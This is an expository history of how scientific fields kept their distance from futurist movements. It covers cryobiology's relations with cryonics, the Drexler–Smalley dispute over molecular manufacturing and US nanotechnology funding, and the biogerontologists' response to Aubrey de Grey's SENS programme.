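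Gregory Fahy, the treasurer who had defended the dog abstracts, did more than most to develop this method. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Gregory M. Fahy* dates his idea of vitrifying organs to 1980 and his first proof, with mouse embryos, to a 1985 paper in *Nature*. Fertility clinics now routinely vitrify human embryos. Fahy later became chief scientific officer of 21st Century Medicine, a California company that Mike Darwin helped found in 1993. The Foresight Institute's *Gregory M. Fahy* credits him with transplanting a rabbit kidney in 2009 after cooling it to −130 °C. The rabbit survived long term, but nobody could repeat such a success reliably.

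Engineers and surgeons at the University of Minnesota found a better way to warm organs, which they call nanowarming. They pump iron oxide nanoparticles into the blood vessels before cooling, and later put the organ in a coil that produces a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which heats the particles throughout the organ at once. *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included Fahy and his colleague Brian Wowk, describes using the technique on rat kidneys. The kidneys remained physically intact but recovered only part of their function, mostly because of damage from the cryoprotectant.

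Darwin claimed in 1991 that cryonicists working "in the closet" had made most of the practical progress in preserving organs. He did not name them, so nobody can check his claim. Cryonics supporters helped to create Fahy's later employer, but Fahy came up with his approach to vitrification and proved it on embryos during 18 years at the American Red Cross, where Meryman also ran a laboratory. The early work on vitrification therefore owed at least as much to a conventional employer as to the movement.

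### Kidneys and brain tissue

In 2023 Han and colleagues on the Minnesota team reported a result that organ researchers had sought for decades. They switched to a less toxic cryoprotectant and cooled rat kidneys at about 20 °C a minute, ten times the minimum rate needed to avoid ice. They stored the kidneys at −150 °C for up to 100 days, then warmed them at 72 °C a minute, above the required rate of about 50 °C a minute. Surgeons removed both kidneys from each of five rats and gave each rat one of the stored kidneys.

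All five rats survived the 30-day study. Their new kidneys took 40 to 45 minutes to start making urine, compared with a few minutes for fresh transplants. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail, peaked on the second or third day and was back to normal by day 23. The donors and recipients came from the same inbred strain, so the organs would not provoke immune rejection.

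Surgeons usually keep a human kidney on ice for less than 24 hours, according to Hosgood and Nicholson (2023) in *Vitrification and Nanowarming. Is this the Future of Kidney Transplantation*. Eden and Dutkowski (2023), in *Prolonging Preservation or Assessment of Organ Quality*, call 100 days of storage a milestone and the longest anyone has kept a solid organ outside the body. Human organs are much larger than rat organs and will need far more nanoparticles. *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* reports that in 2025 the Minnesota group purified 0.72 grams of nanoparticles in two and a half hours and used its improved method in further successful rat transplants.

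The newest results on brain tissue bear more directly on cryonics. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that were 0.35 millimetres thick. They stored the slices for up to seven days and then tested whether the nerve cells could still signal to one another.

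They could, and repeated stimulation still strengthened their connections, a process called long-term potentiation that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one well-studied pathway, responses rose to 138 percent of their starting level, compared with 158 percent in fresh slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the test could easily have missed a real loss. The vitrified slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh ones. Slices exposed to the chemicals but not vitrified showed nearly the same drop, so the cryoprotectant probably caused most of it.

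*Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reported similar success with organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. After warming, the organoids' electrical activity resembled that of untreated organoids, and preliminary evidence suggested that they could be stored for over a year.

These findings weaken the old claim that extreme cold must destroy whatever makes a brain work, but they offer much less support for the idea that anyone could revive a person already in storage. German and colleagues cooled their thin, fresh slices at an estimated 130 °C a second. When Darwin wrote in 1991, cryonicists were cooling patients at 3 or 4 °C an hour, after death and often after a long illness.

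### The repeal, and what exclusion achieved

The Society for Cryobiology dropped its ban in bylaws dated 20 December 2017. *Cryonics* (2018) printed the old and new wording side by side under a headline describing the Society as "no longer openly hostile". The governors made only a narrow change, removing the phrase about freezing the dead but keeping their power to expel anyone they believe is "misrepresenting the science of cryobiology".

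In 2018 the Society for Cryobiology issued a position statement that left the treatment of dead bodies to personal choice and called storing them in the hope of revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Darwin had insisted to Meryman in 1982 that cryonicists had hope, not faith, and the Society had now come to agree with him on that point, though it still placed cryonics outside its concerns. It had already honoured Fahy, whom it lists among its Fellows with Meryman, Mazur and Rowe, and he served as its president in 2022 and 2023.

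It is hard to say whether the ban made cryobiology more credible, because nobody seems to have measured what other scientists or funders thought before and after it. The officers' fears were reasonable, since members of the public often confused the two subjects. Darwin himself says that people looking for cryonics telephoned the Society first. But the bylaw could not do much to prevent this confusion, because few outsiders ever read it.

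Darwin thinks the exclusion deprived cryobiology of its most exciting goal, rich donors and talented recruits. Some people drawn to the subject by cryonics probably did choose other careers, and private money might have produced the kidney results sooner. But a simpler explanation for the slow progress on organs is that, until nanowarming, researchers had no way to warm a large object quickly and evenly. A Society friendlier to cryonics could not have supplied one.

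Cryonicists lost more from the split. Darwin, citing an unnamed manager, says that Meryman threatened the main maker of storage vessels with a boycott in the late 1970s, and that cryonics groups then had no reliable supplier for nearly a decade. They also lost the critics best able to find their mistakes. TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness* observes that cryonics is cut off from disciplines such as cryobiology, which still makes its technical case hard for outsiders to assess. Cryonics has survived as a small practice without becoming a recognised science, and Muehlhauser counts it as a failure of field-building.

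## Nanotechnology and Drexler's programme of molecular manufacturing

Cryonicists contributed little to cryobiology, but futurists made the word "nanotechnology" famous before most chemists and physicists used it. The leading futurist, Eric Drexler, proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules exactly where a design required. Scientists adopted the word for their own research during the 1990s, and by 2003 their best-known spokesman was telling the public that Drexler's machines could never work.

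This movement overlapped with cryonics. In 1999 Drexler was a scientific adviser to Alcor, and his colleague Ralph Merkle was one of its directors.

### Building with molecules

Drexler had the idea for molecular manufacturing in the spring of 1977, while he was a student at MIT working on what people could build in space. Living cells already contain molecular machines such as ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions. Drexler reasoned that if engineers learned to design such machines, they could use them to build better ones. In a 1981 paper he proposed starting with specially designed proteins. He also cited a largely forgotten after-dinner speech from 1959, in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined building tiny factories and arranging individual atoms.

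Drexler took the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device was the "assembler", a molecular-sized machine that holds a reactive molecule against an unfinished product so that a chemical bond forms in the chosen place. Some would be able to copy themselves, and large numbers of them could then make almost anything cheaply. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says in a history of its work that the benefits he expected included manufacturing without pollution, cheap access to space, and cell-repair machines that would cure nearly all disease and make ageing optional. Such machines might also revive people in cryonic storage.

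The technology's potential dangers were as large as its promise. Self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, leaving only "grey goo". Governments might use the technology for war or oppression. Drexler thought commercial and military competition made the technology inevitable, so he argued for preparation instead of a ban. He suggested sealed laboratories, open development by a large consortium, and expert juries to settle disputed facts.

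Drexler later dropped the swarms of assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, describes a desktop factory with molecular conveyor belts and robot arms of various sizes. He expected it to be extremely productive because small machines can work fast. A part a millionth the length of an ordinary one, moving at the same speed, travels a millionth of the distance, so it can complete a million times as many movements per second. If each movement handles material in proportion to the part's mass, a kilogram of this machinery produces a million times as much per second as a kilogram of ordinary machinery.

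### The Foresight community

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 for readers who wanted to know more. About 150 people came to its first conference in 1989, where more than half of the talks were about policy, social consequences, the theory of computation or Drexler's own ideas. Supporters also set up a sister institute that gave small research grants. From 1993 Foresight awarded prizes named after Feynman. In 1996 it offered $250,000 for a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device, which nobody had claimed by 2017.

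Most early members were engineers, and computer scientists were especially receptive. Merkle, himself a computer scientist, explained why in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999): "You can do it on a computer." He admitted that chemists and physicists would take longer to convince.

Even so, laboratory scientists began to attend the conferences. The magazine's reporter went to the one in November 1998, where more than 120 of about 300 participants came from academic or government laboratories and the keynote speaker was Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics. Drexler gave an angry lunchtime speech complaining that nobody was doing serious research on his proposal. He also called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace". Many of the scientists ignored him. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had spoken at two earlier conferences, said that Drexler's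 books had had a tremendous effect on the field but that Drexler himself was now "almost a bystander".

### How scientists used the futurists' word

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced how this happened between 1986 and 2005. They interviewed 16 people and analysed 52 Foresight newsletters, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. In their account, futurists first spread the idea on their own. During the 1990s scientists took up the word and some of the excitement, and after 2000 they controlled the word's meaning and pushed the futurists aside.

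Scientists could borrow the word "nanotechnology" because it was easy to redefine. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for "nanotechnology", meaning the manufacture and measurement of things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Much existing chemistry, physics and electronics fitted this definition, whether or not it involved molecular machines. Drexler also had no exclusive claim to the word, because the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had coined it in 1974 for precision machining.

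Drexler nevertheless reached Congress first, telling a 1992 Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner than any existing industry. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) credits the futurists with bringing nanotechnology to politicians' attention, but Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), did most of the later campaigning. Roco organised a review of foreign research in 1997 and then led a working group across several federal agencies. In March 1999 he presented President Clinton's advisers with a plan costing about $500 million a year.

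Roco's allies had good reason to want a new label, because money for medical research was growing fast while budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the plan was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, told a House committee in June 1999 that a "golden new era" was about to begin. In written testimony he dismissed the futurists' version as fantasy, so Roco's allies were borrowing from the futurists and excluding them at the same time.

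In January 2000 Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), quoting Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. Congress approved about $465 million for its first year, 72 percent more than the government had spent on such research the year before. The official definition of nanotechnology was work at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

Three months after Clinton's speech, the futurists' fears became a problem for the scientists. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines might wipe out humanity, and called for research to stop. Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* (2002) described an escaped swarm of them. Scientists remembered how public opposition had damaged genetically modified food in Europe. The biophysicist Steven Block said that researchers needed to divorce themselves "from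 the lunatic fringe".

The futurists soon lost their place in official discussions. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a House hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology in April 2003, but no futurist took part in the NNI's own workshop on the subject that December. The workshop's report focused on more immediate matters, such as whether tiny particles are toxic.

Granqvist and Laurila conclude that boundary work has limits when scientists take a popular idea from outside science. The old meaning survives among readers and novelists whom scientists don't control. Scientists also worsened the confusion by continuing to promise a revolution while rejecting the best-known description of one.

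### Drexler against Smalley

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters, published in December 2003, in which the two men argued. The exchange began with two objections Smalley had raised in 2001. He assumed that an assembler would need a "finger" to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them and not come off.

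Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that works without water, he was assuming "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated this, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water, although those enzymes do not make steel.

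Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. In what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors and arms would bring them together at the right place and angle and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. An illustration showed how a tool might deposit carbon. The tool pushes a small reactive group into a strained double bond on the product, twists 90 degrees to break one of its bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. Drexler calculated that well-chosen steps of this kind could run a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

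Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. As two molecules react, all their nearby atoms shift at once, and a mechanical arm controls only a few of these movements. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had given a talk to about 700 school pupils and read the best of the essays they wrote for his visit. Nearly half of those essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

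Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley's objection concerned a machine Drexler had not designed. Smalley's question about the list of workable reactions was much stronger, and Drexler answered it with calculations because he had no experiments. Drexler said that *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scrutiny, but that means less if most chemists never tried to test it. Smalley closed by claiming that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy amounted to conceding that the idea could not work, which is a bad argument. Smalley also had a public programme to protect that he had lobbied for, though he thanked Drexler warmly in his first letter and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

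### The study that Congress dropped

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress nearly ordered one. An early version of the 2003 bill to fund nanotechnology called for a study to seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, with a timetable and a research agenda if possible. The final version limited the question to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form a structure without anyone placing them. Chemists had already achieved this, so the study had little reason to examine it.

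The change followed lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the new industry. According to The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, an Alliance official admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked people who complained about this as "denizens of their mom's basements". President Bush signed the act on 3 December 2003, two days after the cover date of the magazine that carried the Drexler and Smalley letters. The act authorised $3.7 billion over four years.

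The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then had to carry out the weakened study. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) reports that at the council committee's workshop that February, two federal officials urged the members to keep to a narrow set of topics, but several refused. One of them, Alan Goldstein, said "we can all go home!" if they did not look into molecular manufacturing.

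The committee published its conclusions in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). By Drexler's summary, which Keiper considered fair, the committee found that the analysis behind molecular manufacturing rests on accepted science and addresses the main technical questions, that only experiments can settle whether the idea works, and that such research deserves support. Drexler's summary presents the findings favourably. The committee also thought that nobody could yet reliably predict such a system's error rates, speed or efficiency, which determine whether a factory is worth building. The review therefore contradicted Smalley's claim of impossibility without endorsing Drexler's forecasts.

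Three years later, Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's programme, not even for the exploratory experiments the committee had recommended.

### Did chemists take the money and drop the aim?

In the account given by Drexler's supporters, Feynman had the vision, Drexler named it, and politicians funded it, but chemists and materials scientists took the money for their usual work. Drexler himself accused the NNI's leaders of abandoning the original aim because fear of its dangers might threaten their funding. Some of what politicians said supports this account. In the House debate on the 2003 act, Representative Michael Burgess looked forward to moving from "an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". That phrase describes Drexler's proposals better than it describes early nanotechnology products such as stain-resistant trousers.

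Richard Jones, a British physicist, replied in a comment on Keiper's post that this account was "hugely misleading at almost every point". He argued that Feynman's speech was a loose set of ideas, and that engineers had since realised some of them in microchips and lasers without Drexler's help. Jones thought the futurists' story also gave Drexler too little credit for his own contribution, the use of biology. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American, and said that scientists in China, Korea and Japan were carrying on with their research and cared little about the quarrel with Drexler.

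Historians have since supplied stronger evidence that the funded science had other origins. McCray, Mody and colleagues (2016) summarise more than ten years of this research in *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities*. They trace the university centres to materials laboratories that the US military funded in the 1960s and to alarm over Japanese microchips in the late 1970s. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which lets researchers see and move single atoms, came from an IBM laboratory in 1981. The historians also find that nanotechnology produced "very little new knowledge" that chemistry, materials science or electrical engineering would not have produced anyway.

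Even the grand promises had a source other than Drexler. Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, shows that the NSF had been linking basic research to national health, wealth and security since its founding in 1950, so its officials already knew how to make such promises when asking Congress for money.

The historians' evidence makes the charge of theft hard to support for the research itself, because most of the chemists had never shared Drexler's aim and so could not have dropped it. The charge is more convincing for the name and the public excitement, which scientists used while it helped them. Nobody has measured how much of the money this excitement brought in. Roco's supporters also had the threat of foreign competition, the semiconductor industry's lobbying and the prospect of grants in many states, which might have been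 enough to secure funding under a duller name.

### What each side had afterwards

The scientists benefited from the separation. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $115 million in 1997 to almost $1 billion in 2004. About a dozen American universities had nanotechnology centres in 2000, and within a few years almost every major university with science departments had a centre or programme. Foresight received no government money, and Drexler said in 1998 that he had never applied to an agency for a grant.

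Few people thought the broad definition was a good one, but it kept this coalition together. Ari Requicha, who worked on molecular robotics, complained to the 2006 review's committee that the definition included ordinary thin films but excluded the placing of single atoms, which are smaller than a nanometre. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have "something so broad that failure is not an option". Foresight's members kept having to rename their goal. They called it "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing", and Peterson expected they would "have to keep migrating".

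The new funding changed careers less than the new label suggests. Most researchers still called themselves chemists or physicists. Colleges trained laboratory technicians for a nanotechnology industry, but those technicians found far fewer jobs than planners had projected. Students who wanted to build Drexler's machines had almost nowhere to do it. Peter Diamandis, who served on the 2006 review's committee and advised Foresight, spoke of a "stigma" on research into advanced nanotechnology.

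Officials still promised the next industrial revolution, but they no longer said what machine would bring it about. Foresight's leaders played down self-copying machines, and in 2005 they adopted the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", which few chemists would have opposed. They kept the original goal of molecular manufacturing, however, and in 2007 published a technical roadmap towards it with the research organisation Battelle.

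### Too hard, or never tried?

As of 2026, researchers can build some things with atomic precision, but nobody has built an assembler or a desktop factory. DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund of Caltech introduced in 2006, uses short strands of DNA to fold a long strand into a chosen shape and hold it there, making millions of copies at once. Researchers can also design proteins not found in nature, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Engineers in Australia use scanning tunnelling microscopes to place phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum processors. The DNA and protein methods mostly rely on molecules assembling themselves in water. The microscopes position atoms mechanically, but slowly and for only a few kinds of structure. A molecular factory would have to combine the microscopes' control with the output of self-assembly.

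Jones gives a technical reason for the lack of progress. Water behaves very differently at the nanoscale than at human scale, so biological machines work on different principles from gears and conveyor belts. The ribosome therefore proves that molecular machines are possible, but it doesn't prove that a shrunken factory would work. Drexler's factory would avoid water, which answers part of this objection but means he can't point to a living example of his design. Jones adds that chemistry with scanning microscopes has proved harder and less useful than people expected.

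There is also a good case that the programme made little progress for lack of trying. In 2005 an anonymous commenter on Keiper's report, who was critical of Drexler's supporters, wrote that they knew of no experimental programme anywhere to develop the basic steps in *Nanosystems*. Drexler had always said that scattered science projects would not be enough, because a factory needs parts that engineers have designed to work together. A much smaller project would have been a useful first test, such as using a molecular tool to deposit a few atoms in the same pattern a thousand times and counting the mistakes. The NNI could have paid for that with a tiny share of its budget.

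American politics cannot be the whole explanation, because governments in Asia and Europe spent heavily on nanotechnology without the American quarrel, and none of them built Drexler's machines. Private backers were also free to try. The software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, and the company has not produced one. The original aim never had a proper experimental test, probably mainly because few of the people able to run one could see a first step likely to succeed. The stigma made it harder to look for such a step.

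## Longevity science and transhumanism

Biologists who study ageing were in a more awkward position than the chemists who pushed Drexler aside. Most of those chemists had never wanted to build his machines, whereas many of the biologists wanted something close to what transhumanists wanted. They had lengthened the lives of worms, flies and mice, and they hoped to do the same for people. They tried hardest to distance themselves from the programme of Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training, who proposed to keep people alive indefinitely by repairing the damage that ageing does.

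### A field with roots of its own

Biogerontology, the study of how ageing works, did not grow out of transhumanism. In the 1930s Clive McCay showed that rodents on a restricted diet lived longer, and over the next two decades other scientists built up gerontology as the American population grew older. Congress created the National Institute on Aging (NIA) in 1974.

Evolutionary biologists explained why animals age. Most wild animals die young, of hunger, cold or predators, so natural selection does little to remove genes that cause harm late in life. It can even favour such genes if they help young animals to breed. This theory does not explain what goes wrong inside an old body. Geneticists gained a way to study that problem in 1988, when scientists in Colorado identified a gene whose mutation lengthened the life of a tiny worm. proto.life's *The Buck Institute, Where the Promise of Aging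 Research Isn't Longevity* (2022) dates the modern field from that discovery.

Transhumanists were therefore supporters of this science more than its founders. They publicised its results, raised money and wrote its most ambitious manifestos. According to Live Science, de Grey's Methuselah Foundation offered a $3.5 million prize fund to scientists who could slow or reverse the effects of ageing.

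### Repairing the damage

De Grey called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. In *Time to talk SENS* (2002), he and several biologists described ageing as a chain in which metabolism, the body's normal chemistry, produces damage, and accumulated damage produces disease. Intervention is possible at any of the three stages, but they argued that changing metabolism can postpone disease only modestly, because the harmful by-products are so basic to how the body works. Treating the diseases of old age is a "losing battle" while damage keeps building up. Removing the damage would break the chain, even if nobody fully understood how the damage arose.

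The plan first listed nine kinds of damage and later seven, including the loss of cells, mutations in mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy) and the build-up of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die. It included a remedy for each, and some were drastic. To prevent cancer, de Grey suggested deleting the genes for telomerase throughout the body. Telomerase rebuilds the protective ends of chromosomes, and most tumours need it to keep growing. Healthy stem cells need it too, so doctors would have to replace those cells regularly.

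In *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), de Grey expected "four-digit lifespans" for many people already alive. Mortality rates give some basis for the figure. If a person's risk of dying each year stays constant at h, their average remaining life is 1/h years. A young adult in a rich country has an annual risk of around 1 in 1,000, mostly from accidents, suicide and violence. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,000 years on average.

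De Grey argued that successive improvements in therapy could achieve this, even if the first therapies did not. He called the required pace of improvement "longevity escape velocity". Normally, a person loses about a year of remaining life expectancy with each year lived. If better treatments add back more than a year each year, remaining life expectancy keeps growing. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that progress never slows for long, even though each new round of repairs has to deal with the damage that earlier rounds couldn't fix.

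SENS also depends on damage being the main cause of ageing, which biologists have not established. *Tragedy and delight* (2011), an essay on the ethics of slowing ageing, calls this the dominant idea in the field but still a hypothesis.

### Keeping "anti-aging" at a distance

Before SENS became well known, biogerontologists were more worried about clinics and companies that sold hormone injections, supplements and special mineral waters. In 2002 a group of scientists issued a public statement warning that nothing on the market had been proved to slow human ageing. *Authors and Endorsers*, by Olshansky, Hayflick and Carnes, lists de Grey among its supporters. Three years later, two of the statement's three authors and at least four of its other endorsers signed a statement against him.

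In *The war on "anti-aging medicine"* (2003), Binstock interpreted biogerontologists' campaign against anti-aging medicine as boundary work to defend the public funding and place in mainstream science they had struggled to win. In *Anti-aging medicine and research* (2004), he added that many biogerontologists were also trying to slow or arrest ageing and substantially extend maximum lifespan. *Boundaries and Labels*, a description of a research project at the University of North Carolina, likewise contrasts two camps that both want to control ageing, and calls the scientists' legitimacy "hard-won but still fragile".

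The biogerontologists therefore couldn't set themselves apart by their goal, but they could point to their evidence and to the fact that they weren't selling treatments. De Grey was harder to classify because he published in journals and sold no pills, but promised more than the people who did sell pills. He acknowledged in *Is SENS a farrago?* that colleagues thought he was endangering the field's respectability.

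Some scientists also used modest forecasts to calm critics of life extension. In a radio debate in January 2004, the biologist David Sinclair told the bioethicist Leon Kass that medicine could extend human life by only perhaps 30 percent, so fears about extreme lifespans were unfounded. Kass replied that modest successes tend to lead to larger ones. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, agreed with Kass on this point. Transhumanists and conservatives thus agreed about what the science might lead to, while the scientists doing it played down that possibility.

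### Twenty-eight scientists against SENS

In November 2005, *EMBO Reports* published *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), in which 28 biogerontologists rejected SENS. The signatories included Linda Partridge, Tom Kirkwood, Leonard Guarente and Robert Butler, some of the field's best-known researchers. The group accused de Grey of treating proposals "not backed up by scientific evidence as though they were scientific ideas". They objected that he had not mentioned that no SENS therapy, on its own, had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They also raised the side effects of deleting telomerase and urged him to seek public research funding, as other scientists do.

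De Grey's reply, *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005), appeared in the same issue. He argued that medicine is engineering, and that engineers do not wait for direct proof that each part of a machine does the whole job. Nobody, he wrote, expected Henry Ford to warn customers that the parts of a car do not move when someone pours petrol on them. He complained that the critics had read one table and missed his published answers to their objections, including those about telomerase. He also wrote that none of the signatories had attended his recent conference, while many scientists who had refused to sign had.

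The car analogy only partly meets the objection. An engine cannot drive anywhere alone, but engineers can run it on a test bench before they build the car. Similarly, biologists could test whether each SENS therapy removed its kind of damage without harming the animal, and in 2005 several had not reached that point. De Grey's argument about funding was stronger. Committees give grants to projects that established scientists think likely to succeed, so telling him to apply for one while declaring his project unrealistic offered him little. The conference attendance is weaker evidence than he suggested, since people who already liked SENS were more likely to come.

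### The *Technology Review* challenge

In 2005 *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, tried to settle the matter by offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Half the money came from the Methuselah Foundation. The five judges, none of them a specialist in ageing, included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold, and Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome. Three of the five entries met the terms.

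The judges preferred the entry by Preston Estep and colleagues, who called SENS pseudoscience, but decided none of the three entries had shown SENS to be unworthy of debate. In his summary, printed in MIT Technology Review's *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2006), Myhrvold placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", expected most of de Grey's claims to be wrong, and criticised Estep's group for name-calling. Brooks thought the group did not understand engineering. The magazine still paid Estep's group its $10,000 half of the prize for careful scholarship, and the group gave the money to a charity that funds ageing research.

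Estep and colleagues replied in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* that they had tried to show that de Grey misrepresented evidence, not that SENS was wrong. Disproving an untested plan that mixes real science and speculation, they said, is extremely difficult. As an example of misrepresentation, they pointed to his use of a mouse study. Female mammals switch off one of the two X chromosomes in each cell, and some of the silenced genes switch back on with age. This change is epigenetic, meaning that it alters which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. De Grey had cited the study as a sign that such changes slow down later in life. According to Estep's group, only mutant mice showed the levelling-off, while in normal mice the silenced genes became more active at every age tested.

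This charge was serious because de Grey claimed that SENS covered every kind of damage that mattered, and he had left out epigenetic changes except where they cause cancer. The judges' summary does not address it. Another entrant, Bret Weinstein, argued in a submission hosted by BreakerMag that the details of SENS were too speculative for anyone to judge fairly by any scientific standard. This helps explain why such a contest was likely to end undecided.

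In a comment reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey treated the outcome as a defeat for his harshest critics. He also dismissed the judges' doubts about SENS because they had studied it only briefly. Estep's side also complained that the judges lacked expertise, but for the opposite reason. The challenge's terms had favoured de Grey, since an idea can deserve debate and still be very unlikely to work. The verdict was fair on the question asked, but it left open whether anybody should fund SENS.

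### From longer life to longer health

During the 2010s, biogerontologists increasingly described their goal as extending "healthspan", the years a person spends in good health. The word dates from the 1960s, but *Against "Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan" as a Goal for Biogerontology* (2025) traces its sudden spread to the 2010s and links that spread to geroscience, an agenda that the National Institute on Aging promoted. Geroscience starts from the observation that age is the main risk factor for heart disease, cancer, dementia and most other chronic illnesses, so slowing ageing should delay them all at once. The Alliance for Aging Research's *The Common Denominator* (2018) made this case to policymakers under the slogan "slow aging and slow disease".

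Some scientists went further and stopped treating longer life as the main aim. Jay Olshansky, who helped write the 2002 statement and signed the 2005 one, argued in 2018 that extending life should no longer be medicine's primary goal for people over 65.

*Against "Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan"* traces this view to geriatrics, where it makes sense. Doctors who treat the old cannot yet change the rate of ageing, so they try to shorten the period of illness before death. Biogerontologists want to change the rate itself, and they cannot choose in advance how that will affect the years of illness. Suppose a person is healthy for 70 years and ill for 10. A drug that halved the speed of ageing throughout life would give 140 healthy years and 20 ill ones, leaving the share of life spent ill unchanged. Something similar has already happened with heart disease. Better prevention and treatment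 saved people from quick deaths, and some of them later died slowly of cancer or Alzheimer's disease, but no doctor would withhold heart treatment for that reason.

The argument is logically persuasive, but it treats the slogan "healthspan" as a research plan. Most scientists who use the word would not reject a drug because it also lengthened life. They chose the word partly for its effect on listeners. Critics of the term suspect that these scientists feared being "tarred with the same brush" as sellers of quack cures and wanted to fit in with better-funded areas of medicine.

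The new language suited funders and influenced both the National Institute on Aging (NIA) and the Hevolution Foundation, a large Saudi backer of ageing research. In the United States, though, research money is still allocated by disease. In 2024 the National Cancer Institute received $7.2 billion, 64 percent more than the NIA. Geroscientists had argued for attacking the common cause of age-related diseases, but the NIA has itself concentrated in recent years on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, which account for much of the growth in its work.

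Clinical trials were a stronger reason for the change. A trial that waited for healthy people to die would take decades, but researchers can count new cases of disease within a few years. Nir Barzilai, a geneticist in New York, designed the Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial on this principle. It is meant to test whether metformin, a cheap and familiar diabetes drug, delays several age-related diseases together.

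The effect on recruitment is difficult to separate from the excitement of the science. *Bridging expectations and science* (2025) counted 32,843 publications with the keywords "anti-ageing" or "longevity" from 1991 to 2015, and over 35,000 in the shorter period since. Some of those papers probably have nothing to do with biogerontology, and a count of papers cannot show whether newcomers joined to make old age healthier or to make lives much longer. The anti-ageing trade also did well, despite two decades of warnings. The same review puts the market for alternative medicine in this area at $63.6 billion in 2023.

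### The return of larger aims

In 2023 de Grey wrote the Dublin Longevity Declaration with Brian Kennedy, the lead author of an influential 2014 paper on geroscience. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Dublin Longevity Declaration*, people had made "a concerted effort" to establish the word "healthspan", for reasons "linked more to perception than reality". Many people, when asked if they want to live longer, picture their grandparents' last years and say no. Kennedy and de Grey accepted that the drugs then in development might add only five or ten years of health, and nothing to maximum lifespan. They called for billions of dollars for riskier ideas, and for more tolerance of failure.

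Some leading researchers and company founders signed it. De Grey had already regained a place at scientific meetings. *ARDD 2020*, a report on a large conference about ageing drugs, summarises his contribution alongside Barzilai's.

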